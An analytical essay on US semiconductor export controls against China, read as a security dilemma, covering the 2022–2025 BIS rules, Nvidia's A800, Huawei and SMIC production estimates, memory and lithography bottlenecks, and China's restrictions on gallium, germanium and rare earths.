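# US chip export controls on China as a security dilemma

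## The security dilemma and the chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and from the machines, software and parts used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rules. *A Seismic Shift*, a paper by analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, called them the most expansive export control action in decades. The US government presented the rules as protection against a military threat, while the Chinese government called them containment. China has since pushed to make its own chips and has restricted exports of minerals that American industry needs.

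The United States and China each describe their own measures as defensive, and both may be telling the truth. International relations theorists call this kind of rivalry a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Whether the chip dispute is a security dilemma matters for policy. When both states are acting out of fear, pressure makes things worse and reassurance can help, but reassuring a state that seeks to dominate means making concessions for no benefit.

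### How fear alone can start an arms race

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. It arises from anarchy, which here means only that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. Each state therefore has to protect itself, and it arms because it cannot be sure what its neighbours intend now or what their next leaders will want. The neighbours can see the weapons but not the motive, so they arm too. The first state takes this as proof of the hostility it had feared and arms further, and all of them end up spending more on weapons without becoming safer.

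*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the idea its standard form. One of its cases is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. The British correctly saw Germany's new navy as a weapon aimed at them, but often overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

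Jervis explained the logic with a game called the Stag Hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, which is everyone's first choice, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. States likewise prefer joint restraint, followed by arming alone, then everybody arming, and last being the only one to hold back. Even when they all want joint restraint most, each may arm for fear of that last outcome. The fear is stronger when a state could withstand less of a loss. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

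The severity of the dilemma also depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether an outsider can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. A line of forts cannot be used to occupy another state's territory, but tanks can be used either to invade or to stop an invasion. Jervis combined the two conditions to describe four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
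|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and crises tempt states to strike first | A dilemma, but both sides may still find compatible ways to be safe |
| **Offensive and defensive measures look different** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; peaceful states get a warning | Doubly stable |

The top row is worse because a state that only wants to be safe buys the same things as a state planning conquest, so other states can learn little about its intentions from what it buys. In the bottom row, peaceful states can recognise one another.

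Two rival models of how to treat an opponent follow from this. In the spiral model, pressure on a fearful rival provokes countermoves, while reassurance calms it. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) describes this model as competition between states that seek only security. In the deterrence model, pressure restrains an ambitious rival, while concessions invite further demands. Applying the wrong model can therefore make the conflict worse. British leaders in the 1930s believed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a frightened Germany, but in Jervis's words it "helped destroy Europe". The opposite mistake is to assume that the other side knows one's arms are defensive. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that a nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues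 them.

A true security dilemma therefore needs two sides that both mainly seek security. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, put the condition this way: both must prefer the status quo to the costs and risks of expansion. He also warned that behaviour alone seldom shows whether the condition holds, since hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile act. Historians of the Cold War could go to the archives. Nobody can yet do that for the chip dispute, but three questions can be put to each move in it:

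1. Was it a response to something the other side had done?
2. Did it make the other side less safe?
3. When one side eased the pressure, did matters calm down?

Answering yes to all three questions favours the spiral model. An unprompted move, or a concession that brought only new demands, favours the deterrence model. The question about easing is the most informative, but for years there was no easing to test it on, until the Trump administration took the less aggressive approach that *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) describes. A failed concession would still not prove ambition. Jervis noted that some states are so insecure that no reasonable gesture reassures them, and that conciliating them is as risky as appeasing an aggressor.

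### From warships to semiconductors

The theory originally dealt with armies and navies. Lim and Ferguson, in *Conscious Decoupling* (2019), applied it to commerce and argued that the two countries were already caught in a "technology security dilemma". Semiconductors were their first example. China was importing about ninety per cent of the advanced chips it needed, and President Xi Jinping had called foreign control of core technology the country's greatest hidden danger. To end this dependence, Beijing set up multibillion-dollar investment funds, bought foreign firms and, according to Washington, stole designs. The United States saw all three as threats and blocked acquisitions, issued indictments and barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei. China then intensified its self-reliance policy of replacing foreign chips, tools and software with domestic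 ones, which alarmed Washington again.

This spiral was under way three years before the October 2022 rules. Lim and Ferguson described it but could not show that both governments were acting from fear. They attributed American policy partly to a desire for technological leadership and market share, which is harder to call defensive than a desire for security. They proposed that the two governments reassure each other, for instance through a legal limit on Washington's power to interfere with chip supply in exchange for more transparent ownership of Chinese firms, but they doubted that either government would agree.

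*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, uses distinguishability to explain why one country's civilian chips would frighten another. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a rival's civilian use of a technology from its military use. Chips are dual-use, so the same processor can serve a shopping website or a weapons laboratory. Kot argues that the hardware cannot be the whole explanation, because Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips has never troubled Washington the way China's rise has. Distinguishability also depends on the country using the chips. Outsiders find it harder to trust a civilian label where the state can pressure private firms and where civilian and military industry are closely connected. China deliberately connects the two through its policy of military-civil fusion, which makes commercial technology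 available to the armed forces.

Kot traces the effect through the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entries justified by military end use rose from 132 to 712. Firms could also challenge individual designations. The smartphone maker Xiaomi and the sensor maker Hesai both sued after the Pentagon, which keeps its own lists, named them as Chinese military companies. In March 2021 a federal judge provisionally blocked Xiaomi's designation, and two months later the Pentagon agreed to drop it. In Kot's account, Washington turned to the country-wide rules of October 2022 once it had stopped believing it could tell Chinese firms apart.

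The evidence fits, though it comes from a single case, as Kot acknowledges. Kot also cites scholarship which finds that the United States mixes public and private institutions in defence innovation more deeply than China does. If such mixing justifies American suspicion of China, it also gives Beijing grounds to suspect the United States.

Kot also asks whether an export control is a defensive response, because it keeps a country's own technology out of foreign hands, or an offensive one, because it stops the other country from developing its industry. Scholars have not agreed on an answer. Jervis's example of forts can serve as a rough test. Refusing to sell finished chips is like building a wall, because it keeps a country's technology at home. Refusing to sell the parts a rival needs to build its own chipmaking machines is closer to an offensive measure, because it hinders industry inside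 the rival's territory. The October 2022 rules included both kinds of restriction.

### Four chokepoints

BIS justified the controls on military grounds. It said that China's armed forces used supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles, and that advanced chips would make Chinese military planning and autonomous weapons faster and more accurate. It also cited human rights abuses. Officials denied any wider purpose. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in November 2022 that the United States was not seeking to decouple from China, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said the following April that the controls were not meant to stifle China's economic modernisation.

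The fullest early account of how the rules worked, Gregory Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (CSIS, 2022), reads rather differently, although Allen supported the rules. It described a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill". The policy relied on four chokepoints, which are steps in the supply chain that one country or a few firms dominate and can cut others off from. The controls at each chokepoint closed a way around the previous ones.

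The most visible control was on AI chips. Nvidia, an American designer, had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China by one brokerage's estimate, helped by CUDA, the software most AI programmers relied on. BIS now required a licence to sell the most powerful chips to anyone in China, with a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse applications. On its own, this restriction would have helped Chinese chip designers by giving them Nvidia's customers, as critics had argued in September 2022, when only the chip ban was public.

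Chip design was a chokepoint because engineers lay out modern chips with specialised software, and the three leading suppliers are all based in the United States. BIS was already denying that software to about 28 listed Chinese chip design and supercomputing organisations. In October 2022 it also invoked the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A factory anywhere in the world that made high-end AI chips for a Chinese designer risked losing its American equipment.

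The controls on manufacturing equipment targeted the remaining route, production inside China. They covered machinery for making logic chips at roughly the 16-nanometre generation or better (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), short-term memory at 18 nanometres, and storage memory with 128 layers or more. They also barred American engineers from servicing machines in advanced Chinese plants. China might build its own machines as a last resort, so BIS also restricted the components.

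BIS set the equipment limit for logic chips at a level that Chinese industry had already reached. SMIC, China's leading maker of such chips, was running a 14-nanometre line, and BIS also blocked older, less advanced equipment for that plant. Allen concluded that Washington was no longer just trying to keep China two generations behind, but was trying to push it below its existing level. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, likewise wrote that the rules aimed to "fatally undermine" Chinese chipmaking.

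National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had announced the change of doctrine in a speech a few weeks before. He said, in remarks that Noema's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* reproduces, that the old "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, no longer suited the times. In certain foundational technologies, the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". His position resembles that of the people in the hydrogen-bomb argument who thought no margin was safe. It also makes mutual security hard to imagine. Jervis observed that if each side feels safe only with the larger army, their shared wish for security does not help them, and a lead with no upper limit is a stronger demand than a larger army.

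### Could the ban have been narrower?

Allen's defence of the breadth of the controls rests on military-civil fusion. If the Chinese armed forces can draw on whatever Chinese companies buy, a ban on military buyers alone does little. Washington had tried such a ban in 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but shell companies bought the chips, and the university went on to build world-leading supercomputers with them. Allen concluded that only ending all sales to China would keep the chips from the military, and called the new policy "an astutely targeted step forward".

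The 2015 case is good evidence that a narrow ban was evaded, but weaker evidence that a broad one would work, since shell companies can get round that too. Allen himself expected evasion to grow. He pointed out that the rules did not cover Chinese-owned data centres abroad, that BIS had too little money and staff, and that allies had not joined. Rasser and Wolf (2023) noted in Lawfare that firms in two allied countries, Japan and the Netherlands, could produce substitutes for some of the American machines within months.

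Critics objected to the scale of the harm. Jon Bateman, writing in *Foreign Policy* in 2022, judged the likely economic cost to China "well out of proportion to Washington's cited military and intelligence concerns", in a passage that Kot quotes, and thought the aim was to keep China from becoming an advanced economic peer. Allen's account contains a partial answer to this objection, since it says that the chip thresholds affected a small share of the market, that China could still buy powerful processors for games consoles, and that Washington was not trying to cause a recession as it had with Russia that year. The two men hardly disagree about what the rules would do to China's advanced chip industry, but they disagree about whether the military danger warranted it. Showing that a narrower ban had failed does not settle that question, because even the only measure that works can do more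 harm than the danger it averts.

As for the three questions, the rules did respond to Chinese conduct, though Allen's list of provocations goes well beyond security to include market access and the suppression of democracy in Hong Kong. The rules also made China less safe, but in a way that fits the theory poorly. Britain's navy endangered Germany as a by-product of guarding British shipping, whereas the chip rules protected the United States only by weakening China. A frightened state can still choose to protect itself this way, but it cannot then tell its rival that the harm was an accident. No easing followed for some years, so the remaining question could not be answered at the time.

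### Nvidia's A100 and A800

BIS made one attempt to separate military and industrial uses from harmless ones by the hardware itself. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Allen gives the processing threshold as 300 trillion operations per second. The legal text multiplies operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operation and sets the threshold at 4,800, which comes to 300 for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, while a gaming chip works mostly alone, so a fast link suggested that a chip was meant for a data centre.

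Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992, which exceeded the first threshold. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second threshold. Within weeks Nvidia was legally offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. A company could still train large models on A800s, but the chips would spend more time waiting for data from one another.

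In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. A score of 4,800 was now enough alone to require a licence, so the A800, at 4,992, needed one just as the A100 did. To stop designers from splitting the same computing power among smaller chips, BIS added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the silicon. This test covered chips scoring as little as 1,600 if their density was high enough. BIS also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, which closed the overseas gap Allen had identified. The update cited military-civil fusion by name. Dropping the link-speed test removed the one technical feature that had distinguished data-centre chips from other powerful processors, and Chinese buyers lost a product that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.

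On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors, and to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

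## How Beijing read the controls, and its drive to make its own chips

In March 2023, five months after the first rules, Xi Jinping told Chinese industry leaders that Western countries led by the United States were practising "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" against China. Bangkok Post's *Xi decries US-led 'suppression' of China* noted that such direct criticism of Washington was rare. Xi also called for private firms to innovate and become more self-reliant. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes him as adding that the campaign had brought "unprecedented severe challenges". Washington had justified the rules by citing missiles and supercomputers, but *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy* (McDonald, 2023) described Xi's charge as one of trying to isolate China and hold back its development.

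Beijing had already begun a legal complaint in December 2022, when it asked for consultations at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the first step in a trade dispute. According to Jaffe (2026), a law article on the case, China alleged that the controls violated several provisions of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A spokesman for the US Trade Representative replied that the WTO "is not the appropriate forum to discuss issues related to national security", as Reuters reported in *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. The United States had also blocked appointments to the WTO's top body for trade disputes, which left some cases unsettled, so China could hardly have expected a ruling it could enforce. This is anarchy in Herz's sense, because no court could judge whether the security claim was honest.

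Beijing made much the same complaint after the US Commerce Department withdrew a standing authorisation from the Chinese factories of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix in August 2025. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs the country's own export controls, blamed "selfishness" and accused Washington of turning export controls into a tool. Because the factories belonged to foreign companies, Chinese officials could present the withdrawal as aimed at chip production in China, whoever owned it.

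Beijing had to weigh Raimondo's and Yellen's assurances that the United States did not want to stifle China's economy against Sullivan's statement that it wanted the largest possible lead. Sullivan had also promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, an essay from early 2026, that the yard was never small. He points out that American officials listed biotechnology and green technology as security concerns along with chips. The 16-nanometre limit also covered chips behind the frontier, because leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5 nanometres in 2022. BIS put the Chinese storage-chip maker YMTC on the Entity List partly because it might supply Huawei, which was also listed, with memory for consumer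 devices such as smartphones. Beijing's own AI plan is largely about the civilian economy, with a goal of 90 per cent integration by 2030, so chip limits look to Beijing like a restraint on economic growth.

All this makes the Chinese reading reasonable, but it doesn't show that fear drives Chinese policy. A leader who wants private companies to buy Chinese products can point to foreign hostility to persuade them, and Xi made the accusation and the request in the same speech.

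### Did the controls cause the drive for self-reliance?

China's drive to make its own chips began before the October 2022 controls. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for domestic substitutes for imported technology. Xi's warning about foreign control of core technology, which Lim and Ferguson cite, dates from 2016. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, find that the 13th and 14th five-year plans, the last two China adopted before the controls, list technological self-reliance as a national priority. Some of this followed American measures, such as the 2015 ban on Xeon processors for military supercomputing centres, but the 2014 fund came before that ban.

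State funding grew somewhat faster after the controls. The fund's first round was about 139 billion yuan. The second, in 2019, was 204 billion, or 47 per cent more, and the third, in 2024, was 344 billion (about $47 billion), or 69 per cent more. The government was already putting in more money every five years, so it might have reached a similar figure without US pressure.

The argument that the controls sped up China's drive to make its own chips rests on how companies behaved. Beijing could finance a chip industry, but it had trouble finding customers for it while Nvidia's better products were freely on sale. Huawei turned to domestic suppliers after the first Trump administration cut it off from American technology in 2019, years before most other Chinese firms had to. By 2024 its Pura 70 smartphones contained 33 components from China and only 5 from elsewhere, according to CSIS's *The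 Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. This timing is consistent with the idea that companies switch to domestic suppliers when they lose foreign ones, although few other companies had engineers like Huawei's.

After 2022 the same pressure reached the rest of the industry. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that American sanctions had given SMIC a captive AI market. In the second quarter of 2026 the company ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity, and its revenue rose 36 per cent from a year earlier. It took in a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8 per cent of it from China. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two Chinese designers were set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. The worldwide AI boom explains part of this growth, because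 it has raised demand for chips everywhere.

The equipment controls had a similar effect one step up the supply chain. According to Triolo, every Chinese factory that cannot buy foreign tools becomes a place for domestic toolmakers to test and improve theirs. Memory factories are especially useful for this because memory does not need the most advanced lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. Toolmakers can then apply what they learn there to processors. CSIS says Beijing had concentrated its support on manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would remain available, but it has since put large sums into semiconductor research.

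Chinese AI companies have not come to prefer domestic chips. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend processors but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it. They switch to domestic chips because they have to, which is the best evidence that the controls changed their behaviour.

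Jin and colleagues tried to measure a related response among software developers. They counted how often developers "forked" (made their own working copies of) language-model repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and compared the weeks around major American policy events with the weeks before. Forks rose by 0.143 per repository per week for repositories associated with China, against 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly restricted computing power. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models. The study shows only an association, since Chinese developers may have had other reasons to take up open models in those weeks. Forking a repository also takes little effort, whereas a company that changes its chip supplier has to rewrite software and risk delays.

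Beijing therefore already wanted to make its own chips, and the controls sped up the effort by leaving Chinese chipmakers with customers they had lacked. By the first test of a security dilemma, whether a move was a response to the other side, the acceleration counts but the start of the drive does not. Self-reliance resembles Jervis's line of forts, since a country that makes its own chips does not thereby threaten anyone's territory. It does make the United States less secure in one respect, because the United States loses the leverage of a chokepoint once China can do without the restricted technology.

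Chinese commentators now present the shift to domestic suppliers as permanent. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, cites industry observers who call it irreversible whether Washington tightens the controls or relaxes them. If they are right, US reassurance would no longer slow the programme, even if fear had sped it up. But a state newspaper would have reason to print this whether or not it is true, since it could help convince Washington that further pressure is useless.

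### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and SMIC manufactures for it. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei's output with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's output rises from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. By number of chips, Huawei's 2026 output would be about a quarter of Nvidia's.

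But Nvidia's chips are much more powerful on average. Epoch AI converts both totals into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million processors equal 880,000 H100s, or about 0.6 each, while Nvidia's equal 23 million, or about 3.9 each. Huawei therefore produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of the uncertainty range.

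Much of this output also depends on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and memory from South Korea. CSIS reports that Huawei used shell companies to get about two million of these dies from TSMC, enough for a million 910Cs, which use two each. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than ten million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before Washington restricted its sale in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of the year's production breaks down as follows.

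| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A third of the processors rely on foreign HBM that Huawei cannot legally replace. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

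Demand is well ahead of supply. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that customers had taken all the available 910Cs, and that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200, a newer relative of the H100. At its annual conference in September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next processor by nine months, but admitted that it could not make enough chips (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

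Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 processors in a rack so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei already sells a system of 384 chips and plans one of 8,192 for the end of 2026. Huawei cannot give every pair a full-speed connection in a system that large, so software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers connecting chips the area where Huawei comes closest to Nvidia, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the largest system works.

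### Lithography, memory and the tightest bottleneck

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and China cannot buy. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines. It splits a layer's pattern and exposes the layer several times to draw finer lines than these machines can print in one pass. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error.

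SMIC has taken this method further than the October 2022 rules were meant to allow. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, reported that SMIC's newest process, N+3, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6 but makes slower and less efficient chips than modern processes do. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre equivalent this decade, and Chinese-made EUV machines to arrive only after 2030.

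Yield, the share of chips that work, is harder to establish because manufacturers rarely publish it. One clue is the design of the Ascend 950, whose two processor dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI suspects that Huawei shrank them to get more usable ones. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so the share of good dies drops exponentially as their area grows. If 70 per cent of smartphone dies of 137 square millimetres work, as Epoch AI assumes for illustration, then at the same defect rate about 18 per cent of dies would work at 665 square millimetres and about 35 per cent at 400. The real percentages may be quite different, but Huawei would still have an incentive to make its dies smaller.

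Huawei plans to get past the density limit by stacking one layer of circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Fortune (2026) put Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC and reported that Huawei intends to reach 1.4 nanometres this way by 2031. Epoch AI takes that to mean density equivalent to a true 1.4-nanometre chip, but with worse power efficiency and higher cost, and expects no stacked Ascend chip before 2030. Most of the tools for bonding layers together fall outside the export controls, and Chinese buyers appear to be taking advantage of this. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter.

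For now, Epoch AI considers HBM a tighter limit than lithography. A processor sits idle when its memory can't deliver data fast enough. This is more of a problem when a language model generates an answer, because it must fetch its stored parameters repeatedly, than when it processes a prompt, which takes more arithmetic per byte of data. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts and gave it slower memory, saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is for generating answers.

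China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is trying to fill the gap. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report from October that the company would begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked. The market leader, SK Hynix, gets about 70 per cent of its chips to work. In tests CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. Because of the shortage, Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers were already charging 20 to 50 per cent more for their AI chips in September. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM, which would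 need nearly a million stacks at four per processor. Huawei's fully domestic output may therefore be lower than the table suggests.

Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, identify SMIC's production capacity, rather than HBM, as the immediate constraint. The two views can be reconciled. Half of Huawei's processors don't use HBM, so a lack of it cannot limit their production, and fifteen designers are competing for the same SMIC wafers. HBM supply limits production of the processors best suited to generating answers, and SMIC's capacity probably limits production of the rest.

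More memory would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026, because it has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 Chinese memory production should cut the first ratio to 11, but Nvidia's better chips should raise the second to 9, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. With domestic HBM alone, Huawei would have about 3 per cent of Nvidia's total memory bandwidth in 2028, compared with about 1 per cent of its computing power.

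### Allen, Triolo and what the controls slowed

Gregory Allen, who had supported the 2022 rules, wrote about Huawei and SMIC again in 2025 in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He endorsed a warning by Gerard DiPippo of the research organisation RAND that Chinese central and local governments would keep supporting high-tech industries even if growth stayed weak and many firms struggled, and that further Chinese breakthroughs should surprise nobody. If Beijing will fund a chip industry in any case, lifting the controls won't end its drive for self-reliance, even if, as critics complain, they provoked it.

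Triolo argues that subsidies were never enough for Chinese toolmakers, which also needed factories willing to try unproven machines, and that the controls forced factories to try them. Chinese companies' purchase records support him. Removing the controls would not necessarily undo the effect, since the toolmakers would keep what they have learned.

Triolo also challenges supporters of the controls to show results, asking, "What has been slowed and what has been the gain?" Epoch AI's figures now provide a fairly good answer to the first half of that question. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, likewise finds that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. The shortages of HBM and advanced lithography that hold Huawei back result directly from American and allied restrictions,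 although its shipments are still nearly doubling. The widening performance gap is weaker evidence on its own, because it could simply mean that Nvidia has sped up.

The gain from the controls is much harder to show. Triolo notes that the US government made no cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rules, and he sees no evidence that any army has a generative AI model that would decide a war. Chinese firms can get "good enough" results by using more of the weaker chips. The harm is already visible. American toolmakers have lost sales that paid for research, and they know less about what happens inside Chinese factories because their engineers had to leave. Supporters can reply that AI's military uses today prove little, and that the controls are a precaution against what it may do for an army later. Triolo dismisses that argument as theoretical.

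The sharpest practical disagreement is over memory. Triolo would lift every control on it, arguing that the restrictions have worsened a worldwide shortage and helped China's toolmakers improve while doing nothing for national security. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that this would ease Huawei's tightest constraint. Lifting the controls only on ordinary memory could still help China make HBM, because manufacturers build HBM by stacking the same kind of memory chip that goes into phones and laptops, and a machine sold for one product can help to make the other. Epoch AI expects HBM's share of CXMT's wafers to rise from 9 per cent in 2026 to more than 30 per cent by 2030.

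## China's restrictions on gallium, germanium and rare earths

China dominates the supply of several metals that American chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Since 2023, while Chinese companies have worked around American export controls, Beijing has used that dominance as leverage, restricting exports of the metals in steps that mostly followed new American measures.

Manufacturers use gallium mainly in compounds. Gallium nitride chips work at higher voltages than silicon chips and waste less power, which suits them to electric cars and military radar. Germanium goes into infrared lenses, solar cells for satellites and the cores of optical fibres. AI processors are made of silicon, so a shortage of these metals hurts the American defence industry more directly than it hurts American AI. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* counts more than 11,000 parts in US military equipment that require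 gallium. It suggests that Beijing restricted gallium first because doing so could show China's power over defence production without much damage to China's own economy.

Both metals are by-products. Refineries extract gallium from the liquor left over when they process bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Germanium comes mostly from zinc residues and coal ash. As China became the world's dominant aluminium producer, the state encouraged refiners to install gallium equipment. Their output flooded the market around 2010, and the resulting price swings drove out most foreign producers. Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016, according to the US Geological Survey. Its *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) puts China's share of primary (newly extracted rather than recycled) gallium at 99 per cent. Estimates of China's share of germanium range from nearly 60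 to 68 per cent. China also produces almost half the world's antimony, which is used in ammunition primers.

An export licence and an export ban differ more in law than in practice. Under a licensing rule, the exporter tells China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) who will use the metal and for what, then waits for approval. Under a ban, officials refuse exports as a matter of policy, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does with the most advanced chips. But officials who issue licences can also restrict exports without announcing it, by delaying approvals or by granting licences for one country and withholding them for another.

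### From licences to a ban

In July 2023, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licenses from August. By then, Japan and the Netherlands had joined the American controls on chipmaking equipment. The ministry said the rule targeted no particular country, and it approved most applications at first. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) believes the rule was a warning. If so, it did not stop the United States from tightening its chip rules that October and extending them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

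MOFCOM responded to the December rules within a day by issuing a notice with two clauses. The first prohibits sales of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, officials must in principle refuse licences to sell gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States, and must check graphite sales more strictly. The notice covers people and organisations in every country, so a Japanese trader who resells Chinese gallium to an American company breaks Chinese law.

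In January 2025 MOFCOM also restricted the technology for extracting gallium, including methods that use a resin to separate the metal from the liquor. The Chinese company Sunresin makes as much as 90 per cent of the world's supply of that resin. Like the American limits on components for chipmaking machines, the restriction makes it harder for the other side to produce a substitute.

China's next step came in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and had little to do with chips. China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. The resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

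### The affiliates rule and the truce

On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule that extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed firms, so it no longer had to find and name each subsidiary. The rule covers any firm that is at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies, and it adds their stakes together (Federal Register, 2025). A firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another is therefore subject to the same licence requirements as its owners.

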